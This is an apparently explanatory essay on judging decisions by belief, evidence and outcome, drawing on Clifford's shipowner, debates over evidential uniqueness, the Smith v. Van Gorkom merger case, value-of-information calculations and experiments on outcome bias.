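Suppose an overhaul means a loss of 10 and would make the ship safe, while a sinking means a loss of 1,000. Sailing without an overhaul is then better only if the probability of sinking is below 0.01. Suppose also that the evidence supports a probability of 0.1, but the owner has convinced himself that it is 0.001. He passes the procedural standard, because sailing has an expected loss of only 1 given his own credence. The expected loss given the evidence is 100, which is 90 more than the loss from an overhaul, so he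 fails the substantive standard. These figures are the same whether or not the ship arrives, and only the fact-relative verdict depends on whether it was sound.

### Does a safe voyage change anything?

Clifford's stated reason is that an action, once done, is right or wrong for ever, whatever its accidental results. This doesn't rule out the fact-relative standard. In the version where the ship is sound, someone who judged by the facts could call the decision right when she leaves port and never revise the verdict. Clifford's principle excludes only judgements that depend on the outcome, such as approving of a rotten ship's departure because the weather stayed calm.

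A better reason is that the owner has the same evidence in both versions when he decides, and treats it the same way. This supports the claim that he was equally irrational in both, but Clifford's claim that he was equally guilty is harder to defend. In the happier version nobody dies, so he is guilty at most of gambling with people's lives. Someone who thinks killing is worse than that can reject "not one jot" while agreeing that both decisions were equally irrational.

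Clifford varies another example in the same way. Agitators who have poor evidence and have made no fair inquiry accuse members of a religious minority of stealing children from their families. Clifford says the agitators would not be honourable people even if a later investigation proved the accusations true.

### The belief and the act

One could object that the owner's fault lies in what he did, since even a man who is certain his ship is sound can have it examined before risking other people's lives. Clifford agrees that people who can't help their beliefs can still choose their actions. But he thinks we can't condemn the act without also condemning the belief, because someone who holds a strong belief can't investigate it fairly. This seems right for the agitators, who would have to weigh the testimony themselves. It is less convincing for the ship, because the owner could hire a surveyor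 who doesn't share his confidence.

Parfit puts the fault entirely in the belief. His example, quoted in *Parfit on Epistemic and Practical Rationality* (2009), is a smoker who irrationally believes that smoking is good for his health. Parfit holds that the smoker's only mistake is failing to respond to his reasons against the belief. He doesn't make that mistake by smoking, so Parfit thinks it would be misleading to call the smoking irrational. *inherited irrationality* (2009), another post on the same blog, replies that the smoker's evidence makes the smoking itself foolish, even if he can't see that it is. Both verdicts can be correct, because Parfit's applies the procedural standard to the act and the reply's applies the substantive one.

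The procedural verdict on the shipowner also depends on when we apply the standard. Suppose that when his doubts were strongest, his credence in a sinking was 0.1, as the evidence supported. Given that credence, sending the ship out without an overhaul was a bad plan, and so was talking himself into confidence and then sending it out. By the procedural standard, stifling his doubts was therefore irrational, though his later order to sail was rational. Clifford relies on this history when he says that the owner "knowingly and willingly worked himself into that frame of mind".

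An owner with no such history, who had always been confident and had paid the repair bills without wondering what they meant, would pass the procedural standard at every stage and fail only the substantive one.

### Decider D

Clifford says that the question is how the owner got his belief, but also that it is whether the owner had a right to the belief on his evidence. These two tests can give different results. Suppose the owner had read a surveyor's report showing that the ship was sound, but ignored it and trusted in Providence as before. His evidence would now support sailing, but he would have formed his belief in the same bad way.

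A fourth doctor in the treatment example, D, illustrates this possibility. D is the doctor mentioned earlier whose credence is 0.9 when the evidence supports 0.5. D is this confident because the patient resembles someone D recently saw with the disease, and D treats the patient. By D's credence, the expected loss is 20 for treating and 90 for not treating. Treating is also the better option by the evidence, so D has no excess loss by either measure. If the patient turns out to be ill, D's belief is true and D also passes the fact-relative standard, even though D had no good grounds for such confidence.

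A check of the chosen option can't detect D's fault. The formula $E_e(a)$ contains the option and the probabilities that the evidence supports, but not D's credence or where it came from. The fault shows up if we change the evidence and D's credence stays at 0.9:

| Probability the evidence supports | Best option by the evidence | D's choice | D's excess loss by the evidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
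| 0.5 | treat | treats | 0 |
| 0.1 | do not treat | treats | 10 |
| 0.02 | do not treat | treats | 18 |

D chose an option that the evidence supports, but did not soundly base the decision on that evidence. Philosophers draw the same distinction for beliefs. Turri, in *On the Relationship between Propositional and Doxastic Justification*, describes two jurors who have followed a trial closely and have good reason to believe that the defendant, Mansour, is guilty. Miss Knowit believes it because of the evidence, and Miss Not because he looks suspicious. Mansour is guilty, so both are right, but only Miss Knowit knows it. According to Silva and Oliveira, in *Propositional Justification and Doxastic Justification*, most epistemologists think that a belief someone has good reasons for isn't justified unless it is appropriately connected to those reasons.

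The connection itself is harder to define. Causal accounts require the reasons to produce the belief, while others require the person to believe that the reasons support it. Silva and Oliveira also discuss a proposal by Cameron Gibbs that suits credences better. On this proposal, a credence rests on a consideration if the person is disposed to revise the credence should that consideration fail to hold. The table in effect tests for this disposition, which D lacks.

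Even someone who uses the right evidence can use it badly. Another of Turri's jurors, Miss Improper, knows about Mansour's motive, his threats, the eyewitnesses and the fingerprints, and she concludes from them that he is guilty. But her only reason for thinking that this evidence makes his guilt likely is her reading of the tea leaves. Turri compares her to a carpenter who has excellent tools and timber but uses them badly. Changing the evidence might reveal her mistake too, if she still read guilt in the leaves when the fingerprints were someone else's. But a few such changes might not reveal it, because her readings could happen to be right each time.

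Turri concludes that philosophers have explained things in the wrong order. In his view, a person has justification for a belief because they have some way of reaching it that would make the belief justified. What the evidence supports for someone then depends partly on what they can work out. If the diner who misreads the laboratory results about the fish has no competent way of reaching the right conclusion, that conclusion was never justified for the diner. A standard that adjusts for ability is more lenient toward the unskilled, but people with the same documents can then receive different verdicts.

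The basis of D's decision made no difference to this one patient's treatment, but it would matter a great deal to a hospital deciding whether D should see more patients.

### James's reply

Clifford concludes that it is wrong "always, everywhere, and for anyone, to believe anything upon insufficient evidence". He tells people who say they are too busy to study the arguments that they should have no time to believe either. The philosopher and psychologist William James replied in an 1896 lecture, "The Will to Believe". The University of Notre Dame's *Take a Leap of Faith* explains that James was defending the right to religious beliefs that the evidence doesn't compel.

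James calls a choice between two hypotheses an option. In the passage included in Oklahoma State University's *Unit 2*, he says an option is genuine when it is living, forced and momentous. This means that both hypotheses have some appeal for the person, the person can't avoid choosing, and a lot depends on the choice. He argues that our "passional nature" may and must decide a genuine option that the intellect can't settle. Waiting for better evidence would itself be a decision, and the person could lose something important by waiting.

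The shipowner can't use this defence. His option was arguably living, forced and momentous, but a surveyor could have settled whether the ship was seaworthy. Princeton University's *The Will to Believe*, a set of course notes, stresses that James's defence doesn't cover questions we can decide on intellectual grounds. James and Clifford could therefore agree about the ship while disagreeing about God.

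Suppose instead that an army will reach the port tomorrow, and there is no time for a survey. The owner has to decide whether to sail, but he can do so without forming a belief about whether the ship is safe. In *Reasonable Religious Disagreements* (2007), the philosopher Richard Feldman gives the example of two travellers on their way to an important meeting who reach a fork that isn't on their map. One can reasonably go left and the other right, but neither can reasonably believe that theirs is the correct road. Clifford allows for this too, since he thinks we often have a duty to act on probabilities that don't justify belief.

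James separates acting from believing less sharply. He measures how alive a hypothesis is by the person's willingness to act on it, and says that willingness to act irrevocably means, in practice, belief. The treatment example counts against this, because a doctor with a credence of 0.25 that the patient is ill should be willing to give even an irreversible treatment at the stakes described, while thinking that the patient is probably well.

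James has a stronger case when the belief itself has useful effects. Feldman imagines a hostage who is more likely to survive if he is optimistic about being released. His optimism may be practically reasonable even though his evidence that he will be released is weak. By the substantive standard, becoming optimistic is a good option if his evidence suggests that optimism helps, but that doesn't mean it suggests he will be released.

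### Does the evidence support only one answer?

Each example so far has stipulated a single probability that the evidence supports. Clifford likewise assumes there is a fact about what the owner had a right to believe. Feldman defends an assumption of this kind, which he calls the uniqueness thesis. It holds that a body of evidence justifies at most one attitude towards any given claim.

Feldman imagines a detective who knows that exactly one of two suspects, Lefty and Righty, is guilty, and who has equally strong evidence against each. Feldman thinks she should suspend judgement rather than believe either one guilty, because evidence against one is evidence that the other is innocent. Feldman also argues that if two detectives disagree because one gives more weight to Lefty's embezzlement and the other to Righty's suspected affair, they need reasons for these weightings. If they have reasons,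 they can compare them, and if they don't, neither is entitled to a conclusion that depends on the weighting.

Permissivists deny uniqueness. One of their arguments begins with James's claim that we want both to believe truths and to avoid errors. A bold thinker gives more weight to believing truths, and a cautious one to avoiding errors. Horowitz explains in *Epistemic Value and the "Jamesian Goals"* that if there is more than one rational way to balance these goals, the same evidence may permit more than one response. *Epistemic risk and permissive rationality (part I)* (2020) makes a similar argument from the range of reasonable attitudes to the risk of error. Thomas Kelly also argues against uniqueness in *Evidence Can Be Permissive* (2014). If two people with the same evidence have credences of 0.7 and 0.6 that a candidate will win an election, it is hard to believe that one of them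 must be irrational.

Schoenfield (2014), in *Permission to Believe*, adds that uniqueness would require improbably precise facts. For example, seeing 28 black ravens might make it rational to believe that all ravens are black, while seeing 27 would not. She also considers whether people who seem to disagree reasonably just have different evidence. This may explain some disagreements, but palaeontologists who disagree about what killed the dinosaurs have largely read the same books and papers. If small differences in their lives counted as relevant evidence, we could no longer say that a palaeontologist has more evidence about the extinction than a philosopher who has visited more grocery stores.

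The best-known objection to permissivism is Roger White's. Suppose your evidence permits you either to believe a claim or to deny it. You could study the evidence, or you could take a pill that gives you one of those beliefs at random. If both beliefs are rational, White asks, why is studying the evidence any better? Schoenfield answers that you have standards for weighing evidence and think they tend to lead to the truth. A random pill might give you a belief that conflicts with those standards, or replace them with standards you trust less. You can't justify your standards without relying on them, but she points out that believers in uniqueness can't either.

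This is a good answer for the person forming the belief, but it is less useful to someone judging another person's decision, who may not share that person's standards. Schoenfield allows that taking the pill and studying the evidence may look equally good from a neutral standpoint, and a court or a medical reviewer is supposed to take roughly that standpoint. *A New Argument for Uniqueness about Evidential Support* argues that permissivists can't explain which cases are permissive, why they are, or how much variation they permit. A reviewer would need at least a rough idea of how much variation is permitted.

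Permissivism can also be more or less extreme. *Extreme Permissivism Revisited* rejects the view that the same evidence can permit one person to believe a claim and another to believe its negation. It notes that permissivism about credences is much more popular. That view requires only that the same evidence sometimes permits more than one degree of confidence in a claim.

### Two doctors and one test result

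Bayesians can state the disagreement in terms of priors, the credences a person has before getting any evidence. Meacham (2013), in *Impermissive Bayesianism*, explains that all Bayesians require people to have coherent credences and to update them by conditionalization, so that the new credence in a claim equals the old credence in that claim given the new evidence. Impermissive Bayesians allow only one set of priors, and moderate permissive Bayesians allow several. Extreme permissive Bayesians, whose view is often called subjective Bayesianism, allow any coherent priors.

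Suppose two doctors are considering the same patient. Before the patient has any tests, one has a credence of 0.05 in illness and the other has 0.2. They both know that a test gives a positive result for 80% of ill patients and 20% of healthy ones. The result is positive, so each doctor should multiply the odds of illness by 4:

$$\frac{P(\text{ill}\mid +)}{P(\text{well}\mid +)}=\frac{P(\text{ill})}{P(\text{well})}\times\frac{0.8}{0.2}.$$

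For the doctor who started at 0.05, the odds go from 1/19 to 4/19, a probability of about 0.17. For the doctor who started at 0.2, they go from 1/4 to 1, a probability of 0.5. The treatment threshold is still 0.2. The table also includes a second positive result from an equally accurate test whose errors are independent of the first test's.

| Starting credence | After one positive result | Best option | After two positive results | Best option |
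| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.05 | 0.17 | do not treat | 0.46 | treat |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | treat | 0.8 | treat |

On the extreme permissive view, neither doctor has made a mistake. What the evidence supports depends on the priors, so after one result it supports 0.17 for one doctor and 0.5 for the other. Each doctor's credence $c$ equals the evidential probability $e$, so $E_c$ and $E_e$ are the same function. The procedural and substantive standards then give the same verdict on everyone who has coherent credences and updates them correctly. They differ only for people who ignore new evidence or update on it badly.

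On the extreme view, whether Doctor A's credence of 0.1 was reasonable depends on A's credence before the test. If A started at 0.2 and moved to 0.1 after a positive result, A misread the test. But if A started at 1/37, the positive result raises the odds from 1/36 to 1/9, so A should now have a credence of exactly 0.1, and the decision not to treat would pass both standards. The excess loss of 30 in the original example depended on the evidence supporting a credence of 0.5 for everyone. A reviewer who accepted the extreme view would have to find out what A believed before the test, which few medical records would contain.

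More evidence reduces the disagreement. After two positive results the doctors' credences still differ, but both should treat. The results bring them closer only because they agree about how reliable the test is. A doctor with coherent priors could also take a positive result as a sign of health, and further positive results would then make the disagreement worse.

Few people would call that doctor reasonable, and Meacham discusses a philosophical example with the same problem. Call something "grue" if it is green and was observed before 2020, or if it is blue and was not. Every emerald observed before 2020 was green, which fits both the hypothesis that all emeralds are green and that all are grue. On the extreme view, someone could rationally end up more confident that all emeralds are grue than that all are green. Against the opposite view, Meacham imagines a newly created person with no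 evidence at all. It seems odd that rationality should require this person to have one particular credence that there are several thousand chickens nearby.

Meacham thinks there is strong reason to reject the extreme view, though not the moderate one. Part of the reason is that credences should match known chances. If the doctors know only that their patient was picked at random from a group in which 20% are ill, both should start with a credence of 0.2, and the one who started at 0.05 has made a mistake. If they have no such figure, the principle doesn't settle where they should start. Stronger principles tell people to spread their credence evenly over possibilities they have no reason to distinguish. These principles could select a single set of priors, but Meacham argues that White's defence of them fails.

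Moderate permissivism weakens the substantive standard less, because the correct decision depends only on which side of the threshold the credence falls. If the evidence permits any credence from 0.3 to 0.7, the doctor should treat, because every permitted credence is above the threshold of 0.2. If it permits any credence from 0.17 to 0.5, neither doctor in the table violates the standard. A different loss for treatment would move the threshold, and the same range might then fall entirely on one side of it.

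The dispute over uniqueness affects whether a reviewer can tell the doctor who didn't treat after one positive result that this was a mistake. It matters in this case even though Schoenfield, in *What Is at Stake in the Permissivism Debate?*, suggests that on some views the dispute is close to merely verbal.

Clifford's shipowner is irrational even on the extreme view that any coherent priors are allowed. He began with serious doubts, learned nothing new about the ship, and ended up confident. Whatever his priors, conditionalization doesn't allow his credence that the ship will sink to drop from, say, 0.1 to 0.001 without new evidence. An owner who never had doubts is harder to fault, because he might have coherent priors on which frequent repairs are a sign of a well-kept ship. Criticising him requires some limit on which priors are reasonable.

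## The Trans Union merger: evidence the decider had and evidence it could have had

Clifford blames his shipowner mainly for how he treated what he already knew, though a surveyor could have told him more. People can weigh everything they know fairly and still be at fault for not finding out more. The Delaware Supreme Court's well-known judgment in *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985) concerned this second fault. The court held that the directors of Trans Union, a railcar company, had been grossly negligent in agreeing to sell it, although nobody accused them of dishonesty and no court had found the price too low.

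### Twenty minutes and no documents

Trans Union was a publicly traded holding company that earned most of its money by leasing railcars. It had plenty of cash but too little taxable income to use its growing tax credits. In September 1980 its chairman and chief executive, Jerome Van Gorkom, who was close to mandatory retirement, began to think about selling the company.

The chief financial officer, Donald Romans, had done rough sums on a leveraged buyout, in which the buyer borrows most of the price and repays the debt from the company's cash flow. The debt looked easy to repay at $50 a share and very difficult at $60. Van Gorkom settled on $55 and asked the company's controller whether a buyer could repay the loans within five years. The controller found that $50 million to $80 million would still be owed. Van Gorkom still took the $55 price to Jay Pritzker, a takeover specialist he knew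 socially, and within a week Pritzker was ready to offer it if the board decided by the evening of Sunday 21 September. So the $55 was an estimate of what a buyer could finance, and nobody had worked out what the company was worth.

The board met on the Saturday. Of the nine directors present, only Van Gorkom and the company's president knew beforehand what the meeting was for. Van Gorkom spoke for twenty minutes. The directors had no valuation study and no written summary of the terms, and copies of the merger agreement arrived too late to study. Van Gorkom didn't tell them that he had proposed the price himself or how he had chosen it. Senior managers had heard about the offer an hour earlier, and almost all of them opposed it. Romans opposed it because he thought the price was too low, but he told the board only that $55 was at the low end of what he considered fair and that his studies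 were not valuations.

The directors approved the deal after about two hours. Van Gorkom signed the agreement that evening at a party he was hosting for the opening of the Chicago Lyric Opera, although neither he nor any other director had read it.

The offer looked generous beside the market price of about $38. The stock had not traded above $39.50 since the start of 1975, and the trial court calculated the premium as 48% over the last closing price. Holders of 69.9% of the shares later voted for the merger, and holders of 7.25% voted against it. Alden Smith, a shareholder, had already sued. The trial court found for the directors, but the Supreme Court reversed by three votes to two.

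### Liability for failing to ask

Delaware's business judgment rule presumes that directors were informed, acted in good faith and honestly believed they were serving the company. Anyone who challenges their decision has to rebut that presumption. In this case the dispute was over whether the directors were informed, which required them to have considered "all material information reasonably available to them". They would lose the rule's protection if they had been grossly negligent in informing themselves.

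The majority held that good faith was irrelevant to that question. This makes sense, because a sincere belief that $55 was fair doesn't show that the directors tried to find out whether it was. The majority also saw no need to decide whether the price was bad. The plaintiffs had not claimed that it was grossly inadequate, and the trial court had made no such finding. The Supreme Court sent the case back for a hearing on the fair value of the shares as of 20 September 1980, and damages would be owed only to the extent that this value exceeded $55.

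The court therefore judged the breach by what the directors knew or could have learned, but based the damages on what the company had really been worth, which is close to a fact-relative standard. If the fair value had turned out to be $50, the directors would have been just as negligent but would have owed nothing under this formula.

The directors argued that later events had vindicated them. The investment bank Salomon Brothers spent three months looking for a better offer and listed over 150 possible buyers, but the search ended without a firm offer above $55. The majority rejected this "post hoc approach", much as Clifford held that a safe voyage would not excuse the shipowner. It also thought the search proved little, because the amended agreement allowed Trans Union to leave the Pritzker deal only for a completed or definitive agreement with someone else. The buyout firm KKR offered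 $60 in December and withdrew within hours. General Electric's credit arm was prepared to offer $2 to $5 more than Pritzker but needed another 60 to 90 days, and Pritzker refused to extend the deadline. These episodes suggest that $55 may have been low, but they don't prove it.

The shareholders' vote did not excuse the directors either. The court found that they had also breached a duty of candour, because the papers they sent to shareholders did not disclose, among other things, that the board had never studied what the company was worth.

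### Two meanings of "available"

The directors sent shareholders some further facts two weeks before the vote. The majority said these facts were either "already at their disposal" or accessible to all the directors "if they had asked the right questions". The first kind is possessed evidence and the second is obtainable evidence. The word "available" covers both, so a standard that refers to "the available evidence" is ambiguous unless it specifies which kind.

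The board seems to have neglected some of the evidence it had. Van Gorkom and other directors had long thought that the market undervalued Trans Union's stock, yet the board judged the offer by its premium over the market price. If the market price was too low, a price 48% above it could also be too low, so relying on the premium looks like a mistake even by the directors' own beliefs. They might reply that on that Saturday they took the market price to be accurate, and the court's majority thought that they apparently did. But they had received no new evidence to explain why they had changed their minds.

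The board lacked other facts that it could have obtained. No director asked Romans why he put $55 at the bottom of his range, asked to see his study, or asked Van Gorkom where the price had come from. By the court's count, the board had 36 hours left before Pritzker's deadline, but it did not even consider pausing the meeting and resuming later that day.

Whether evidence was possessed or only obtainable also depends on who the decider is. Van Gorkom knew how he had arrived at the $55 price, so he possessed that evidence, while most of his colleagues could have obtained it. The court treated the directors as one because they had presented a single defence. One of them, Thomas O'Boyle, had missed the September meeting because he was ill, but when he tried to separate his case from the others' after the judgment, the court told him he was too late. If one director's knowledge counts as the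 board's, then the board already possessed the crucial fact, and its fault was failing to pass it on to the people voting.

Justice McNeilly, dissenting, complained that the majority opinion "reads like an advocate's closing address to a hostile jury". He accepted the majority's account of the business judgment rule and disputed only how the majority applied it. The five inside directors had worked at Trans Union for a combined 116 years, and the five outside directors had a combined 78 years of experience as chief executives. That summer the board had reviewed a five-year forecast and a Boston Consulting Group study of every subsidiary, which had taken eighteen months to prepare. McNeilly thought such directors could make an informed decision on the spot. The majority answered that nobody had mentioned either document at the meeting and that neither was a valuation.

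McNeilly has a point, since the evidence people possess includes what they already know, and these directors needed less briefing than strangers would have. However, they could not have learned from their experience with railcars that their chairman had chosen the price to suit a buyer's financing, and would have had to ask him.

### What Delaware changed

*'Smith v. Van Gorkom' on its 15th anniversary* (2000) says the ruling startled the corporate world because a board acting in good faith had lost a case about a merger at a large premium. *Proceduralism* (2023) counts it as the first of three Delaware decisions within eighteen months that weakened the business judgment rule. According to *Cooking Caremark?*, the state's legislature intervened in 1986 at least partly because of a perceived crisis in directors' insurance after the judgment.

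The Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law* now lets a company's charter free directors from paying damages to the company or its shareholders for a breach of the duty of care. The charter can't free them from liability for disloyalty, bad faith, knowing violations of the law or improper personal benefits. Jones Day's *Delaware Authorizes 102(b)(7) Exculpation of Senior Officers* (2022) notes that companies typically adopt such a clause. Since August 2022, charters can also protect senior officers, but not against claims that the company brings or that shareholders bring on its behalf.

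These clauses remove the damages but leave the duty in place. A court can still issue an injunction, as the National Law Review notes in discussing the change for officers. According to the law firm Mintz (2022), an outside adviser can be liable for helping an officer breach the duty of care even when the officer is protected. So a board that behaved like Trans Union's would still be in breach today, but its members would probably not have to pay damages if they had been honest and loyal.

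This seems a reasonable compromise, because it lets a court find that a decision was badly made without ruining the people who made it. The directors' lawyer told the court that the plaintiffs wanted more than $100 million from nine individuals, which is a lot to pay for carelessness at one Saturday meeting.

Company lawyers call the demand for informed decisions "process" review. They contrast it with "substantive" review of whether a decision was wise, which Delaware courts mostly avoid. *The Duty of Care and the Business Judgment Rule* quotes a footnote from the Delaware Supreme Court's later case *Brehm v. Eisner* (2000). Under that footnote, courts do not defer to decisions reached by a "grossly negligent process", which includes failing to consider material facts that were reasonably available. Process review requires much more than the procedural standard, despite the similar name.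 A director who sincerely but wrongly thinks there is nothing more to learn can meet the procedural standard and still fail process review. The lawyers' usage is closer to Simon's, in which "procedural" refers to the quality of deliberation.

### Elster's conditions

The social theorist Jon Elster defines rational action in a way that helps to separate the board's possible faults. He sets three conditions:

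1. The action is the best way to satisfy the person's desires, given their beliefs.
2. The beliefs are as well supported as possible, given the person's evidence.
3. The person has gathered the right amount of evidence, given their desires and the limits on what they could find out.

The first condition is the procedural standard. The second concerns the evidence the decider had, and the third concerns the evidence the decider could have had. Elster also requires the right causal connections. Doing the right thing by luck isn't enough, and a belief isn't rational if it is right only because two opposite biases cancelled out. Doctor C fails this requirement because a habit made up for a mistaken credence.

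The Trans Union directors arguably met the first condition, since accepting the offer made sense if they believed that $55 was a fair price and that the offer would lapse on Sunday. They probably failed the second, because they relied on a market price they distrusted, and they clearly failed the third. A decision can also fail only the third condition. If the directors had concluded only that $55 was somewhat more likely than not to be fair, Romans's remark might have supported that conclusion, but they would still have had too little evidence for a sale worth $690 million.

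### How much a test is worth

The third condition asks for the right amount of evidence because finding things out has a cost. In the treatment example, suppose the doctor can order a test that is never wrong. After the test the doctor treats the patient only if the patient is ill, for a loss of 20, so the expected loss is $20p$, where $p$ is the probability of illness. Without the test, the doctor's best option has an expected loss of 20 or $100p$, whichever is smaller. The value of the test is the difference:

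$$V(p)=\min(20,\,100p)-20p.$$

| Credence in illness | Expected loss without the test | Expected loss with a free test | Value of the test | Worth a price of 5? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 | 20 | 18 | 2 | no |
| 0.5 | 20 | 10 | 10 | yes |
| 0.1 | 10 | 2 | 8 | yes |
| 0.01 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | no |

At a price of 5, the test is worth ordering if the probability of illness is between 0.0625 and 0.75. Pauker and Kassirer derived thresholds of this kind.

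Adding the test changes some earlier verdicts. Doctor A, with a credence of 0.1, passed the procedural standard by not treating. Now A's expected loss is 7 with the test, counting the test itself, and 10 without it, so A fails by A's own credence. A doctor with a credence of 0.5 who treats without testing also fails, with an expected loss of 20 instead of 15, although treating is the right choice when no test exists. Similarly, accepting $55 may have been better for the Trans Union board than refusing it, but asking questions first was better than either.

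Some obtainable evidence is not worth getting. The less accurate test in the example of the two doctors gives a positive result for 80% of ill patients and 20% of healthy ones. If a doctor starts with a credence of 0.5 that the patient is ill, a negative result lowers it to 0.2, which is exactly the treatment threshold. No result would make it better to withhold treatment, so the test is worth nothing to this doctor. It is worth 2.8 to a doctor who starts at 0.1, which is still less than its price.

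The same reasoning helps to sort the complaints against the directors. Suppose they saw a 10% chance that a full outside valuation would raise the price by $5 a share, making the valuation worth 50 cents a share. If waiting for it meant missing Pritzker's deadline, a 3% risk of losing the $17 premium would cancel that gain. The directors therefore had an arguable case for not commissioning a valuation, and the court agreed that the law didn't require one. They had almost no case for failing to question Romans, who was in the room. The court presumed he would have told them that his figures were rough and the offer was inadequate, and those answers could have changed votes.

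When a decider could have obtained more evidence, it is better to judge them on the evidence they possessed and to include getting more among their options. Suppose Doctor A neither runs the perfect test nor treats the patient, who is in fact well. Given A's evidence, "test first" was the better option, so skipping the test was a mistake whatever the result would have been. One could instead judge the final choice by what the missing evidence would have shown. The test would have been negative, so A would have been right not to treat, but with a perfect test this is just the fact-relative standard again. The majority's reasoning on the breach mostly fits the first approach, since it found negligence without deciding whether a proper valuation would have come out above $55.

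Whether a doctor should test depends on whose probabilities are used to calculate the value of the test. The evidence supports a probability of 0.5, at which testing has a total expected loss of 15 and withholding treatment without a test has an expected loss of 50. Suppose one doctor has a credence of 0.1, another has a credence of 0.01, and both withhold treatment without testing. By the evidence, each has an expected loss 35 higher than necessary, but only the first is at fault under the procedural standard. The second values the test at 0.8, less than the loss of 5 it adds, so declining it is sensible given that doctor's credence.

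The surer people are, the less a check seems worth to them, so extreme overconfidence makes skipping the check seem justified. The same is true of an AI model that is too confident about its situation to test it. Making the test cheaper would help only up to a point, since the second doctor would still refuse it if it cost more than 0.8. This doctor does fail Elster's second condition, though, because the evidence never supported a credence of 0.01.

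## An operation that ends well or badly: how people judge decisions in experiments

The philosopher Frank Jackson (1991), in *Decision-theoretic consequentialism and the nearest and dearest objection*, describes a doctor, Jill, who has three drugs for her patient John. Drug A will relieve his illness without curing it. One of drugs B and C will cure him completely and the other will kill him, but Jill can't tell which is which. As in the mineshaft case, she should prescribe drug A, the safe option, although she knows it isn't the best one.

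Suppose partial relief means a loss of 10, death a loss of 1,000 and a full cure no loss. Jill's credence that B is the cure is 0.5, which her evidence supports. The expected loss is 10 for A and 500 for B or C, so A passes both the procedural and the substantive standard. A is certain to fail the fact-relative standard, because the curative drug would have been better by 10. Fred Feldman, who retells the case, doubts that utilitarians can make their theory more practical by switching to expected utility. Expected utility is unusually easy to apply to Jill's problem, since even a very rough idea of the odds is enough to rule out B and C.

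The result of a single prescription is weak evidence of how well the doctor chose. A reckless colleague who picks B or C at random for a similar patient has an even chance of curing the patient and getting a better result than Jill. A long series of results is more informative. Over five such patients, the colleague does better than Jill only if all five survive, which has a probability of 1/32. But people who judge a decision often know only one result.

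### The same decision with two endings

In *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) tested whether results affect how people judge a decision even when they know everything the decider knew. In one of their cases, a 55-year-old man has had to stop working because of chest pain. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. His physician decides to operate, and the operation either succeeds or kills him. Counting only years of life, the operation offers 0.92 × 15 = 13.8 expected years, against 10 without it, so the decision is defensible whether or not he survives.

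The first experiment had 20 participants, all students at the University of Pennsylvania. Each rated 15 medical decisions on a scale from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct, with the opposite choice inexcusable). Baron and Hershey reminded them in the instructions to rate the thinking behind each decision, and placed cases that differed only in outcome far apart in the questionnaire.

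| Decision | Mean rating after success | Mean rating after failure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Physician chooses heart surgery | 0.85 | −0.05 |
| Patient chooses heart surgery | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Physician chooses liver surgery | 0.45 | −0.30 |
| Patient chooses liver surgery | 1.05 | 0.35 |
| Physician orders a worthless test, then treats anyway | 1.15 | 1.20 |

The experiment also included two pairs of cases about a choice between equally good tests, where the gap in ratings was over a point. Across all seven pairs, ratings were 0.70 higher on average after a success. Participants rated the successful case higher 44% of the time and the failed case higher 9% of the time. Otherwise they rated the two equally. Many said they had repeated the earlier answer they remembered, so the design may have understated the effect.

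Baron and Hershey call this effect outcome bias. They asked the last eight participants whether outcomes should count in such ratings. Seven said no and one was unsure, but the seven showed the bias anyway. Four of the eight said they had ignored the outcomes, yet each rated successes higher, by 0.29 to 1.43 points.

In a second experiment, Baron and Hershey looked for an explanation. A death might draw attention to the arguments against operating, so they asked 41 participants to rate the importance of each argument. The ratings shifted with the outcome when a physician had chosen surgery, but not when the patient had chosen it or when the decision was about testing. Attention to arguments therefore explains at most part of the bias.

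In the third experiment, people rated decisions about gambles on a scale from −30 to 30. In one case, a man could have $200 for certain or an 80% chance of $300. The mean rating of his decision was 7.5 when he gambled and won, and −6.5 when he gambled and lost. When he took the $200, the rating was 15.1 if the gamble would have lost and 9.3 if it would have won. The outcome of a gamble he had declined changed how people rated his thinking, although it had no effect on what he received.

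### A replication with 692 people

Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the heart surgery case with 692 online participants. They registered their hypotheses and analyses in advance. Each participant saw only one version, so nobody could compare a success with a failure or repeat an earlier answer.

The physician's decision received a mean rating of 1.81 after a success and 0.45 after a failure, a difference of 1.10 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.94 to 1.26). When the patient had made the decision, the means were 1.76 and 0.90, a difference of 0.77 standard deviations (0.62 to 0.93). The corresponding effects in 1988 were 0.53 and 0.21, but the change of design makes the sizes hard to compare. All four mean ratings are above zero, so on average people still thought the decision was correct after the patient died,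 though less clearly.

The participants' views on whether outcomes should count were very different from those of the eight students in 1988. On a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely yes), the average answer was above 4 in every condition. The 44 people who answered 1 or 2 also showed the bias, with means of 1.71 after success and 0.96 after failure, but with so few people the size of the effect is uncertain.

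Most participants therefore did not violate a standard they said they accepted. It is less clear whether, on reflection, they would accept judging decisions by their outcomes. They answered the question just after rating the decision, so some may have been defending their rating, and others may have taken "the outcome" to include the risk of death. Aiyer and colleagues also required everyone to confirm whether the operation had succeeded before giving a rating, which they acknowledge may have suggested that the outcome mattered. By the substantive standard, the ratings are mistaken whatever the participants thought about outcomes, because the evidence was the same in both versions.

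### When an outcome is evidence

One good defence of judging decisions by their outcomes is that outcomes can be evidence of what the decider knew. Suppose a small operation is worth doing when the risk of death is 2% but not when it is 14%. A hospital board knows that half of a surgeon's patients faced each risk, but not which risk a particular patient faced. If the patient dies, the probability that the risk was 14% rises from 0.5 to 0.14/(0.14 + 0.02), or about 0.88. If the patient survives, it falls to about 0.47. Assuming the surgeon knew the risk, the board should think worse of the decision after a death.

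Baron and Hershey accept this reasoning. They note that people sensibly hold inquiries into disasters and rarely into policies that turn out well. They also allow that it may make sense to punish people more for worse results, since it is usually hard to find out what someone knew. But they designed their experiments so that the outcome would give no evidence about the quality of the decision. If everyone knows that the risk was 8% and that the physician had no other relevant information, a death isn't evidence of a higher risk or of what the physician knew.

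Participants might still suspect that the physician knew more or operated badly. In the third experiment, Baron and Hershey addressed the first suspicion by telling people that a fair roulette wheel decided every gamble. In the fourth, they told 29 participants that the physician who made the decision never performed the operation and could not have found any more information. Participants also predicted the physician's future competence on a scale from 0 to 100. Even with those who thought outcomes should count left out, predictions were 3.4 points higher after good outcomes. Although this difference is small, the outcome should not have affected the predictions at all.

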